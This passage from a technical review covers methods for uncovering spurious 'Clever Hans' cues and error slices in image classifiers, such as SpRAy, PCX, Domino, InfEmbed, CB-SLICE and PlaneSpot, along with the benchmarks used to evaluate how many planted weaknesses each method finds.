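Clustering pixel heatmaps works best when a cue stays in one place, like a watermark. Anders and colleagues therefore also clustered images by the relevance of neurons in the network's intermediate layers, which LRP already computes on its way back to the pixels. Deeper layers tend to respond to the same object wherever it appears, so clustering by their relevance can group images whose heatmaps look different.

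The layer that gave the clearest separation depended on the cue. The laptop lids and a group of pictures of mountain bikes with a grey border and a watermark separated most clearly at the pixels. For "swimming trunks", the separation was greatest at an intermediate layer. There the researchers divided the pictures into 32 clusters, removed one cluster at a time, and gave the highest rank to the cluster whose removal lowered the separability score the most.

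The two highest-ranked clusters contained valid pictures of swimming trunks that looked alike. The third showed men's bare upper bodies. Anders and colleagues considered the bare chest a Clever Hans cue because it often accompanies swimming trunks but is not part of them. Automatically treating the top cluster as a flaw would have removed valid pictures and left this cue in place.

Even a better score could not entirely remove the need for judgement, because whether a bare chest is a legitimate clue depends on what the classifier is for. Relying on it might be harmless in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it would matter to a shop that wants to recognise trunks on a hanger. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), which applies SpRAy to both heatmaps and intermediate layers, also leaves a person to decide whether an outlying cluster reflects valid behaviour.

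### Repairing the model

Once a person has confirmed a cue, the cluster supplies examples with and without it for repairing the model. Anders and colleagues call their approach Class Artifact Compensation. One version adds the cue to images of other classes and continues training, so that the cue no longer predicts the class. On coloured MNIST, this brought accuracy on fully coloured images close to the normal 99%, whereas some of the original networks had fallen to about 10%. A faster version, which needs no retraining, finds the direction in the activations that represents the cue and removes the variation along it. The researchers tried this on a skin-lesion classifier that associated coloured plasters with harmless moles. When they added the plaster direction to the activations at one layer, the average probability of the correct diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.30, and the repair restored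 it to 0.96. That test favours the repair, because it removes the same direction that the researchers had added. On real pictures, the direction may also include things that merely accompany the cue. In a classifier of men's and women's faces, an attempt to suppress shirt collars also suppressed visible ears and did not reliably suppress collars worn by women.

### Can explanations reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

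All of this assumes that explanations contain enough information to expose an unknown cue. Adebayo and colleagues doubted this. Besides running the study with 200 participants, they compared the attribution maps of models with a planted cue to those of normal models, using a similarity measure on which 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak and anything over 0.75 as high.

Some of their results pose serious problems for any method that relies on such maps. When they planted a blurred background as the cue, the similarity between the affected models' maps and a map marking the blur was only 0.13 to 0.35. The maps also raised false alarms. When a healthy model received an image with a tag it ignored, the similarity between its map and one marking only the tag was 0.41 to 0.81, depending on the task and type of map.

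But Adebayo and colleagues did not test clustering across a dataset. They assumed that a user of attribution maps would inspect them "one sample at a time". The closest they came was an analysis of ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and groups similar segments into concepts. They tested only the cutting step, which isolated the tag in 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the blur and a striped pattern. They also used four kinds of attribution map, none of which was LRP.

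Clustering answers part of the objection because it searches the whole dataset, including the images with the cue, so the user doesn't have to know in advance which ones to pick.

However, clustering cannot restore information missing from the maps, so it would probably not help much with the blur. It could even make false alarms more convincing. If the maps highlight a tag that the model ignores, the tagged images may form a cluster, and only a test such as removing the tag would reveal the mistake. The planted tag would also have been a hard case for SpRAy, because every X-ray in the affected class had it.

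*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) defends explanations more directly, arguing that some kinds may be effective at revealing unknown cues. It proposes a way to compare how well different kinds do this. The most relevant experiment for SpRAy would repeat the study with 200 participants and give some of them explanations that a program had already grouped.

### From places to concepts

Heatmaps show only location, so later methods group images by the neurons that contributed to the prediction and use example pictures to show what each neuron responds to.

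Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, developed prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX). For each training image of a class, PCX records the relevance LRP assigns to every neuron in a layer. It then fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to these records. The mean of each Gaussian is a *prototype*, a typical way the network recognises the class. For flamingos, one prototype might combine feathers, red colour and water.

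A user can compare a new prediction with the nearest prototype, neuron by neuron, to see how unusual the prediction is and why. For example, a flamingo picture might have unusually high relevance for water and unusually low relevance for red.

PCX can also reveal cues that a network uses for most images of a class, which SpRAy may miss. In the "carton" class, the prototype's most relevant concept was the Chinese watermark that Anders and colleagues had found, so the watermark was part of how the network normally recognised cartons. Dreyer and colleagues also examined images far from the prototype and found a cluster of images showing cats sitting in cartons, for which the network used the cat as evidence of a carton.

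Other prototypes exposed mistakes in the data. The class "tiger cat" included tigers, and the class "passenger car", which is meant for railway carriages, included buses. Blur had become a cue for "Windsor tie" because many of the training pictures were low-resolution.

The researchers also compared grouping images by relevances with grouping them by activations. They took eight related animal classes at a time, such as eight kinds of cat, fitted eight prototypes without the class labels, and checked how well new images fell into the right groups. Relevances scored 56%, 67% and 71% on three networks, while activations, which also record things that don't affect the prediction, scored at most 42%. This fits the failure of the activation-based detector on CIFAR-10, but the test used animal classes as a stand-in for strategies and included no planted cue. PCX also needs a fair number of images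 per class, and the user has to choose the number of prototypes.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) organises a network's neurons instead of the images. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the 30 or so image patches that activate it most strongly and feeds them to a version of CLIP, a model that gives pictures and text comparable embeddings. The average embedding of the patches describes the neuron, so a user can search the network's neurons by typing a word such as "watermark".

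Users can search SemanticLens by typing a word for something they suspect a network relies on, but they can also use it without a suspicion. They list the concepts that should matter for a class, and SemanticLens reports important neurons that match none of them. For the class "ox" in the network ResNet50v2, manual inspection of such neurons revealed palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which appear with oxen in ImageNet photographs.

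To find out how much these cues mattered, the team generated pictures that contained the cues but no ox. The network's ox score separated pictures with a single cue, such as palm trees, from real ox pictures with an AUC above 0.98. Testing one cue at a time would have missed most of the cues' effect. When the pictures showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of them.

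The team then examined 26 more ImageNet classes, and in every one the network relied partly on background or other unintended concepts, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". This does not establish a false-alarm rate of zero, because the result depends on which concepts the team listed as valid, and a cue can be relevant without causing many errors.

### Models that supply other models

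The networks discussed so far learned from labelled images. Many developers now start from a foundation model, which has learned general-purpose embeddings from a large dataset without labels for their particular task, and train a small classifier on those embeddings. A Clever Hans strategy in the foundation model can affect every classifier they build this way.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for unexpected strategies with BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a model gives two images similar embeddings. BiLRP divides the similarity among pairs of features, one from each image, and requires neither class labels nor a specific task.

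They applied it to PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images. A classifier they trained on its embeddings recognised COVID-19 in X-rays with an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over patients with and without the disease. But in the more varied of the two X-ray collections, the classifier wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who did not have it. A possible reason, found with BiLRP, is that the embeddings of COVID-19 patients were similar partly because their X-rays had similar text printed on them.

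CLIP also relied on the garbage-truck watermark, treating two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. Two other foundation models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck. When the researchers added the logo to every picture in a test with eight kinds of truck, a CLIP-based classifier's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The same data can produce a Clever Hans strategy in one model and not in another. The researchers think the training method is partly responsible, because CLIP learns to match images with captions, and text in an image is often useful for that.

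In another case, a simple program detected manufacturing defects by comparing photographs of products with photographs of flawless ones. Explanations showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a method of shrinking the photographs that improves image quality and smooths out such detail, the program missed 26% of defects, up from 4%.

These tests on changed data are strong evidence that the cues matter. BiLRP searches a dataset less completely than SpRAy because it explains one pair of images at a time, and a dataset of 10,000 images contains about 50 million pairs.

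Dreyer, Hufe and Berend (2025), in *From What to How*, searched several versions of CLIP more systematically. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations using a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry tends to represent one recognisable concept. Their method estimates how much each entry contributes to a prediction and how well its meaning fits the class, then picks out entries that contribute a lot but fit poorly. It found hundreds of surprising entries. Some came from flaws in the datasets or from text in the images, and others from words with more than one meaning, in the way that "crane" can mean a bird or a machine.

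*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to automate the judgement as well. It maps how concepts inside a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, contribute to one another. It treats a concept as spurious if the model relies on it to recognise a class but the two rarely occur together in unbiased data. It estimates how often they occur together by combining images from ImageNet and two other collections, and gives freight cars and hummingbirds as examples of classes with spurious cues.

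A watermark that is common in only one collection should fail this test. A bare chest might well pass it, because people in swimming trunks are usually bare-chested in any collection of photographs. The rule can replace human judgment when a cue is peculiar to one dataset, but it would probably miss a cue that is common across datasets and still irrelevant to the task.

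## Domino: grouping a classifier's errors

The methods described so far group inputs by how a model reached its outputs, whether or not the outputs were right. Developers often start from the mistakes instead. A developer with 2,000 misclassified images wants to know whether the errors are unrelated or whether a few weaknesses each account for hundreds of them.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that groups a classifier's errors and names each group in words. It also introduced a benchmark of 1,235 cases for comparing the method with earlier ones. The main example is detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Collapsed lungs are often treated with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray, and some classifiers have learned to look for the tube. These classifiers tend to miss collapsed lungs without a drain, which are the cases that still need treatment.

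### The slice discovery problem

Suppose there are *k* slices, and let sⱼ be 1 for an input that belongs to slice *j* and 0 for any other input. In the example, one slice contains collapsed lungs without drains and another contains normal lungs with drains. A classifier *h* underperforms on slice *j* if its average score inside the slice falls short of its average score outside by more than some margin ε:

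E[ℓ(h(x), y) | sⱼ = 1] < E[ℓ(h(x), y) | sⱼ = 0] − ε

Here *x* is an input, *y* is its true label, and ℓ is a measure of performance, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A slice discovery method receives the classifier and a labelled dataset, but not the values of sⱼ. It returns a set of slicing functions ψ, each of which takes an input with its label and answers 1 for "in the group" or 0 for "not in the group". The method succeeds if, for every true slice *u*, it returns some function *v* for which

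P(sᵤ = 1 | ψᵥ(x, y) = 1) > β

The fraction of the group that belongs to the true slice must exceed β. The group doesn't have to cover much of the slice, so a group of 12 patients without drains would satisfy the condition even if the dataset contained 400 more such patients.

The hard part is making each group of errors reflect a single problem. Any method can return a group with a 100% error rate by listing all the errors, but that list usually mixes several problems. Eyuboglu and colleagues require each group, or slice, to match a concept that an expert in the field would recognise.

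### Embedding, grouping and naming

Domino first embeds every image with CLIP so that it can later compare groups of images with phrases. CLIP learned from ordinary pictures with captions and represents X-rays poorly, so for medical data the researchers trained similar models on X-rays and EEG recordings paired with doctors' reports.

The second step fits a mixture model. Such a model assumes that each item comes from one of several groups, and estimates both what the groups look like and which items belong to which. For each group, Domino estimates its share of the data, where its embeddings lie and how widely they spread, how often each true label occurs, and how often the classifier gives each answer. It chooses the estimates that maximise the log-likelihood

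Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

where zᵢ is the embedding of image *i*, yᵢ is its true label, ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction, and Sⱼ stands for membership in group *j*.

The exponent γ sets how much weight Domino gives the label and prediction relative to the content of the image. Suppose a classifier wrongly predicts "bird" for a picture of an empty sky. Group A contains mostly empty skies that it classified correctly, and an equally large group B contains mostly empty skies that it misclassified as birds. The picture looks more like those in A, so its embedding is 1,000 times as likely under A. But "bird" makes up 90% of the predictions in B and only 10% in A, so the prediction is 9 times as likely under B. With γ = 1, Domino assigns the picture to A, because 1,000 is greater than 9. With γ = 10, the factor of 9 becomes 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, so Domino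 assigns the picture to B.

Eyuboglu and colleagues set the weight γ to 10. Such a large value makes sense because the embedding contains up to 256 numbers, which would otherwise outweigh the label and the prediction. They advise users to lower γ when the groups look incoherent and raise it when the groups contain too few errors, so someone has to look at the results to choose γ.

Domino fits 25 groups to all the images, including those the classifier got right, then returns the groups in which the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of true labels. It could fail to return a group with equal numbers of false alarms and misses, because the two mixes would match. To keep different kinds of error apart, the fitting starts from groups that each contain almost only one kind of outcome, such as false alarms.

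In the last step, Domino names each group. It averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. The result represents what sets the group apart from that class. Domino compares it with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest. For ImageNet, the candidates were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

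### A benchmark of 1,235 settings

To test Domino, the researchers took datasets with detailed labels, altered the training data so that a classifier would do badly on a known slice, and hid the slice labels from the search. They kept only cases in which accuracy really was at least 10 percentage points lower on the slice. The benchmark has three kinds of slice:

- In 202 settings, the slice is rare and makes up 1–10% of its class.
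- In 706 settings, the label correlates with another attribute, as collapsed lungs do with drains. The slice contains the images in which the two disagree.
- In 327 settings, 1–30% of the labels in the slice are wrong.

The main measure, precision-at-10, is the fraction of a returned group's ten clearest members that belong to the true slice. It is calculated for whichever group matches the slice best. People naming a group usually look at only a few examples, so the score fairly indicates what they would see, but it doesn't measure how many of the group's other images belong to the slice.

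Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For ordinary photographs, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first for 35% of rare slices, 41% of correlation slices and 39% of mislabelled slices, which are good results for a choice among thousands of phrases. Domino may have missed some of the other 64% of slices because it returned real weaknesses that the benchmark doesn't record, which a trained classifier can have.

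On photographs, Domino scored nearly 15 points higher in precision-at-10 with CLIP embeddings than with the classifier's own activations. It did just as well with BiT, an image-only network, so training on text doesn't seem to be the reason. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, probably because a classifier that relies on a cue has to represent the cue in its activations.

When every method received the same embeddings, Domino's mixture model scored 0.639 on rare and mislabelled slices in photographs, about twice as high as the next-best method. But on correlation slices, it did worse than a baseline that only sorts images by true label and prediction. Correlation slices make up more than half of the benchmark and are the kind that a Clever Hans strategy produces. If a classifier relies on drains to detect collapsed lungs, for example, most of the cases it misses will have no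 drain, so the baseline can find this slice just by listing the misses. But the baseline doesn't describe what the listed images have in common, so someone still has to notice what is missing from them.

### Other ways to group errors

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) introduced GEORGE, one of several predecessors of Domino, in *No Subclass Left Behind*. GEORGE clusters each class separately using the classifier's own activations. They argue that a classifier's decision depends only on these activations, so if it does worse on one part of a class than on another, the distributions of activations in the two parts must differ at least somewhat. In a skin-lesion classifier, the activations separated harmless lesions with a coloured patch from those without one, although no label recorded the patch.

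d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, don't divide up the whole dataset. Their method looks for a region of the activations where the average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, is as high as possible. The region must cover a minimum share of the data, 2% for images, or it would shrink onto a few extreme cases. In a test on Amazon reviews, the first region contained reviews in Spanish, which a classifier trained on English had consistently called negative. The individual reviews with the highest loss were nearly all reviews whose star rating contradicted the text, so simply sorting the errors by size would have hidden the pattern.

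Barlow, the method in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), groups images with a decision tree, which splits them by whether a feature is above or below a threshold, so each group comes with a simple rule. The features come from a second network, trained to resist tiny changes to the pixels.

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) groups test images by the training images that affected them. Its method, InfEmbed, estimates how much the loss on a test image would change if the model were retrained without a given training image. It summarises these effects in a list of 100 numbers for each test image, then clusters the lists. One group of ImageNet errors combined vine snakes with analogue clocks. The training images most harmful to this group all showed a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin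 snake.

In the table, UMAP shortens embeddings while keeping neighbours close together, and principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the directions in which the embeddings vary most. K-means assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres.

| Method | What it embeds | How it shortens the embedding | How it groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | The classifier's activations | UMAP, to at most two numbers | Clusters each class separately |
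| Spotlight | The classifier's last-layer activations | It doesn't | Searches for one high-loss region at a time |
| Barlow | A second network's activations | It doesn't | Decision tree |
| Domino | CLIP or a similar model's embedding | PCA, to 128 numbers | Mixture model with labels and predictions |
| InfEmbed | Effects of the training images | Approximation with 100 numbers | K-means |

On Domino's benchmark, InfEmbed had the higher precision-at-10 in eight of the nine combinations of data type and slice type. For rare slices in photographs, it scored 0.65 to Domino's 0.40. InfEmbed needs the training data and access to the model's internals, whereas Domino needs only the model's predictions.

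### What errors can reveal about a cue

All these methods have trouble detecting a cue that leads the classifier to correct answers. Suppose a test set contains 100 horse pictures, and 20 of them carry a copyright tag like the one in PASCAL VOC. A classifier that relies partly on the tag recognises all 20 tagged horses and 64 of the 80 untagged ones, for an accuracy of 84%.

None of the 16 errors to group shows the tag. If ten are pictures of foals lying in long grass, a good method will report that the classifier has trouble with foals in long grass, which is true and useful but doesn't reveal the tag's effect. Nobody would check how many errors are untagged without already suspecting the tag, and about 13 of the 16 would be untagged even if the tag made no difference, because 80% of all the pictures are untagged.

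Now suppose someone edits the tags out, and the classifier recognises only 5 of those 20 horses. The tags had hidden 15 errors, almost as many as the test found.

The tag is much easier to find when it causes errors. If the test set also includes ten tagged pictures of cars and the classifier labels them all as horses, those ten false alarms share an obvious feature and could form their own group. If instead all 100 horses carry the tag and the classifier labels them all correctly, there are no errors to group.

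SpRAy could find the tag in the original test set because the 20 tagged images have similar heatmaps. Domino might also put these images in one group, since it fits groups to all the images. But it would discard the group because the classifier's predictions for them match the labels.

In the benchmark for Domino, the correlations between the label and the cue run from 0.2 to 0.8. Even at 0.8, if the label and the cue are each present in half of the images, they disagree in 10% of images, and the cue can mislead the classifier on those. The results therefore don't show how well any method would find a cue that always matches the label, which is the hardest case.

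Wang and colleagues give an example of how much the test set matters. They added an artificial signal, such as a tag, to every hand X-ray of one age group in the training data but not in the test data. The classifier failed on that age group in testing, and InfEmbed found the failures. About 80% of the training images that had contributed most to the errors carried the signal. If the test X-rays had carried the signal too, the errors would not have appeared. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test data must contain the kind of error the user wants to find.

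### Starting from descriptions

Domino's groups and their names can also be hard to interpret. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) cites "a photo of setup by banana" as an example of the descriptions that methods like Domino produce. Its own method describes the images before grouping them instead of after.

HiBug2 shows pairs of images to one of OpenAI's GPT models, which proposes attributes that differ between the images, such as the object's colour or the amount of background clutter. The model also proposes attributes that might make the task difficult, and then tags every image. Each combination of tags defines a possible slice, so every slice has a description from the start.

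The number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 attributes and four possible tags for each, there are 72,960 combinations of three tags. Adding a tag can never make a group larger, so if fewer than ten images are tagged both white and indoors, HiBug2 can skip every combination that adds a third tag to those two. For combinations of four tags, the search ran about 510 times as fast as checking each combination separately.

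Chen and colleagues tried HiBug2 on classifiers of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. They counted a combination of three tags as an error slice if a classifier's accuracy on images with those tags was more than 20 percentage points below its average. They found 1,086 such slices for ResNet18, a standard network, and 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, two models trained on images and text. One of ResNet18's weaknesses was confusing white teddy bears that weren't holding anything with polar bears.

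These counts are almost certainly higher than the number of separate weaknesses. Many of the slices overlap, and some could be due to luck. Suppose a classifier is right 78% of the time on every kind of image. On a group of ten images, it has about a 5% chance of getting five or fewer right, which would make the group an error slice. Among 1,000 such groups, around 50 would be error slices by chance.

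The slices help repair the model, which is better evidence that they are useful. Adding 10% more training images, chosen from the worst slices, raised ResNet18's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen images raised it to 81.7%.

### Grouping errors by concept

HiBug2 and Domino both use a second model to describe the errors, and its description may not match their cause. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by studying concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts concepts, such as whether a bird is medium-sized or the background is a lake, then computes the label from those predictions alone. If the label is wrong, either the model got a concept wrong or it combined the concepts badly.

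CB-SLICE first finds the concepts that matter most for the misclassified images by setting each concept to "present" or "absent" and measuring how much the predicted class probabilities change. It then clusters these images by their scores for those concepts, favouring groups whose members share the same true and predicted concepts. To explain a group, it reports the concepts that most strongly determine which images belong to it.

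This can distinguish errors that would look the same in a list of wrong answers. In one experiment, the model had to add two handwritten digits. One group contained images in which it had misread the right-hand 3 as a 2. In another, it had read both 1s correctly but still got the sum wrong, because 90% of the pairs of 1s in its data were red and these were not. A developer might fix the first problem with more varied examples of the digit 3, and the second with more pairs of 1s that aren't red.

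Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with earlier methods on four datasets, each with two known slices. Waterbirds has land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, CelebA has photographs of faces, MetaShift has cats and dogs indoors or outdoors, and MNIST-Sum is the addition task. The table gives precision-at-10 for models that learned the concepts first and then the labels.

| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | CB-SLICE |
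|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE did best on three datasets and about as well as GEORGE on the fourth. The researchers also measured the purity of whole groups. On Waterbirds, 72% of the clearest examples in Domino's best-matching groups belonged to the true slice, but only 17% of all the images in those groups did, compared with 70% for CB-SLICE. The researchers think part of CB-SLICE's advantage comes from grouping only misclassified images.

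A bigger reservation is that CB-SLICE's list of concepts included the relevant ones from the start. The researchers included the background among the concepts for Waterbirds and added "red" to those for MNIST-Sum. This is reasonable for testing whether the method can pick out the right concept, but it means that somebody had already thought of the cue. Someone listing concepts for recognising a horse would probably not include "copyright tag". CB-SLICE also works only on concept bottleneck models, so a developer with an ordinary classifier would have to train a new model, which might not make the same mistakes.

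### Beyond image classifiers

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends slice discovery from models that assign one label to an image to object detectors, which mark where things such as cars appear. It embeds each error together with its surroundings, which often help explain it. For example, one detector mistook three barrels for a car, and the wider view showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle sidecar. After clustering the errors, VISLIX adds similar correct detections so that users can see how often the detector fails in that kind of situation.

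*GH-ESD* (2025) also deals with individual objects, but it asks a language model to suggest failure patterns and combines these with descriptions of image regions. *FailureAtlas* (2025) studies text-to-image models. It tries combinations of objects and attributes, starting with simple ones, and found 247,430 error slices among the 439,467 combinations it explored for Stable Diffusion 1.5. As with HiBug2, such a large number reflects how fine-grained the search is more than how many separate problems there are.

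In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) built a version of Domino that shows GPT-5 mini ten images from each group and asks what they have in common. It could identify artificial disturbances that they had added to pictures of dogs. With military vehicles, it grouped images by their surroundings, and the descriptions of different groups overlapped. They concluded that the results did not yet justify full automation. In the military test, the same version of CLIP classified the images and produced the embeddings. If CLIP confuses two vehicles because it represents them similarly, its embeddings may do little to explain the confusion.

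In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) propose involving a person in the search for a language model's errors. They begin with a mistake by GPT-5, which answered "Montreal" when asked whether London or Montreal is further north, perhaps because it associates cold places with the north. A program could look for similar mistakes, ask a person whether each one belongs to the same pattern, and use the answers to improve the search.

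They tested this idea on online comments, using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. The program mostly did best when it requested labels for the comments with the least certain predictions. For a slice called "disagree", it reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 comments labelled. A simple classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels when it used sparse autoencoder features, compared with 81.0% with 3,500 labels when it used the raw activations. A small neural network did better on the raw activations.

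These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how common the slice is. If 80% of the comments lie outside it, a program that always answers "outside" will be right 80% of the time. The slices were also categories people had defined in advance, so the experiment measures how easily a program can learn to recognise a known slice, and discovering an unknown one is harder.

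## How many planted errors slice discovery finds, and what people conclude

The benchmark for Domino planted one slice in each classifier, so it could not show how well a method works when a classifier has several weaknesses. It also could not measure false alarms, because a returned group that doesn't match the planted slice may still be a real weakness. Two linked studies from Carnegie Mellon University addressed these gaps. In the first, Plumb and colleagues built classifiers whose weaknesses they fully knew and counted how many each method found. In the second, people looked at groups of images and wrote down what they thought a classifier got wrong, and the researchers checked their answers.

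### Classifiers with known weaknesses

The first study's test, SpotCheck, uses computer-drawn pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text. The classifier has to decide whether a picture contains a square. The pictures in each dataset vary in six to eight properties, such as the colour of the square, whether there is a circle and whether the background is speckled. Each property has two equally likely values.

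A planted slice is the set of pictures that share a combination of five to seven properties, for example a speckled background, an orange striped square and some text. A slice defined by five properties contains about one picture in 32, and one defined by seven contains about one in 128. The researchers gave every training picture in the planted slices the wrong label so that the classifier would learn to get those pictures wrong. They then confirmed that it was almost always wrong inside the slices and about 99% accurate outside them. The classifier therefore had no other sizeable weaknesses, so any returned group that matched no planted slice was a false alarm.

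Gentler ways of planting a slice often failed. In trials with 50 classifiers, mislabelling a random half of the pictures in each slice produced all the intended weaknesses in 36 classifiers, and mislabelling 30% did so in only five. Leaving the slice out of the training data never worked, because the classifiers still generalized to the unfamiliar combinations. SpotCheck therefore plants extreme weaknesses, where a model learns to be wrong every time, while a natural weakness usually means that a model is wrong more often than elsewhere.

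### Scoring a list of groups

The scoring starts with the *precision* of a returned group *G* for a planted slice *S*, which is the share of the group that comes from the slice:

precision(G, S) = |G ∩ S| / |G|

The bars stand for the number of pictures in a set. A group belongs to a slice if its precision is at least 0.8. The *recall* of a slice is the share of its pictures that appear in the groups belonging to it, taken together:

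recall(S) = |(G₁ ∪ G₂ ∪ …) ∩ S| / |S|, where G₁, G₂, … are the groups that belong to S

A slice counts as found if its recall is also at least 0.8. The two overall measures follow:

discovery rate = number of slices found / number of slices planted

false discovery rate = number of groups that belong to no slice / number of groups returned

Measuring recall helps prevent conclusions that are too narrow. In one of Domino's published examples, the planted slice was people wearing glasses, but Domino returned only images of men wearing glasses. Someone looking at them might wrongly conclude that the classifier was biased against men. Combining groups still gives a method credit for returning "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" separately, since a person can work out that the problem is zebras.

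Suppose a classifier has three planted slices, A, B and C, with 100 pictures each, and a method returns five groups:

| Group | Pictures | From A | From B | From C | Highest precision | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | A |
| 2 | 50 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 | A |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 57 | 0 | 0.95 | B |
| 4 | 120 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 0.67 | none |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.20 | none |

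Groups 1 and 2 share no pictures, so together they cover 87% of A, and A counts as found. Group 3 covers only 57% of B, and no group belongs to C. The discovery rate is 1/3 and the false discovery rate is 2/5. Every picture in group 4 comes from a planted slice, but the group counts as a false discovery because it mixes two problems that a person would have to separate.

The results depend heavily on the thresholds. If both were 0.5, group 4 would belong to C and cover 80% of it, and group 3 would cover enough of B. The discovery rate would rise to 100% and the false discovery rate would fall to 20%.

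The researchers also calculated the published false discovery rates more leniently than the formula suggests. Each method ranks its groups, and they counted only as many from the top as it took to reach the method's discovery rate. In the example, that would be groups 1 and 2, for a false discovery rate of zero. They also left out classifiers for which a method found nothing. Someone who reads all ten groups should expect a larger share of useless ones than these rates imply.

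### PlaneSpot and the synthetic results

Plumb and colleagues also introduced a method called PlaneSpot. It takes the classifier's last-layer activations for all the images of one class and compresses them to two numbers per image. The compression uses scvis, a program that biologists developed to tell cell types apart, which is a similar problem because some of the groups may be very small. PlaneSpot then adds a third number, the classifier's confidence in the right answer multiplied by a small weight. It fits a mixture model to the three numbers to group the images, and ranks large groups with many errors first.

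Compressing each image to just two numbers seems to help. In a separate test on 50 classifiers, PlaneSpot's discovery rate was 0.85 with two numbers and 0.53 with sixteen.

The main test covered 100 classifiers with one to three planted slices each. Every method could return up to ten groups. The last column of the table gives results on photographs.

| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic | False discovery rate, synthetic | Discovery rate, COCO photographs |
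|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Most of the methods did well on the synthetic pictures, but the test was fairly easy because the pictures vary in only a few ways and the classifier fails on nearly every picture in a planted slice. PlaneSpot's result also calls for some caution because its designers created the test. Domino scored lower partly because it uses CLIP, which was probably trained on few pictures like these. When the researchers ran Domino on the classifier's own activations instead, its discovery rate rose to 0.80 and its false discovery rate fell to 0.02.

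### The drop on photographs

For a more realistic test, the researchers used COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes with the objects labeled. Each classifier had to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture. The planted slices were single objects, such as zebras, or combinations, such as elephants with people or bicycles without a backpack.

Planting errors was less reliable here, so the researchers trained 90 classifiers with mislabelled slices and kept the 65 that had learned all the intended weaknesses. A classifier had learned a weakness if it detected at least 20 percentage points fewer of the objects inside the slice than outside it. The researchers also lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5. Even so, the best method found less than half of the slices, and Spotlight's rate dropped from 0.79 to 0.14. The gap between PlaneSpot and Domino is modest given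 that each rate has a standard error of 0.05, and Domino did better when the classifier had only one planted slice, defined by a single object.

The researchers could not calculate a false discovery rate for COCO, because a classifier trained on photographs almost certainly has weaknesses that nobody planted. A group of blurry dogs, for instance, could be a false alarm or a real weakness. The unplanted weaknesses may also lower the discovery rate by taking places on the list that planted ones would otherwise fill.

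A smaller experiment used OpenImages, another large photo collection. The classifiers had to tell birds from other animals, and the planted slices were kinds of bird, such as chickens. Discovery rates ranged from 0.39 for Barlow to 0.61 for PlaneSpot, but a method had to cover only 30% of a slice for it to count as found. The four methods ranked in the same order as on COCO. The exact rates depend as much on the thresholds and the planted slices as on the methods.

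### What makes a slice hard to find

On the synthetic pictures, every method found a smaller share of the slices when the classifier had more of them, and false discoveries became more common. Results from classifiers with a single planted slice, like those in Domino's benchmark, are therefore probably too optimistic. Missing a slice can also do harm later, because fixing one weakness often makes a model worse on others, and a developer who doesn't know about the others will not notice.

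Narrower slices, meaning those defined by more properties, are also harder to find, probably because they contain fewer images. Spotlight was the only exception on the synthetic images, and there were no exceptions on COCO. On COCO, when the researchers tried to plant more slices in one classifier, it was less likely to learn the errors in the narrow ones, which made the effects of number and narrowness hard to separate. Both effects remained when they trained two further sets of classifiers, one varying only the number of slices and the other only their narrowness.

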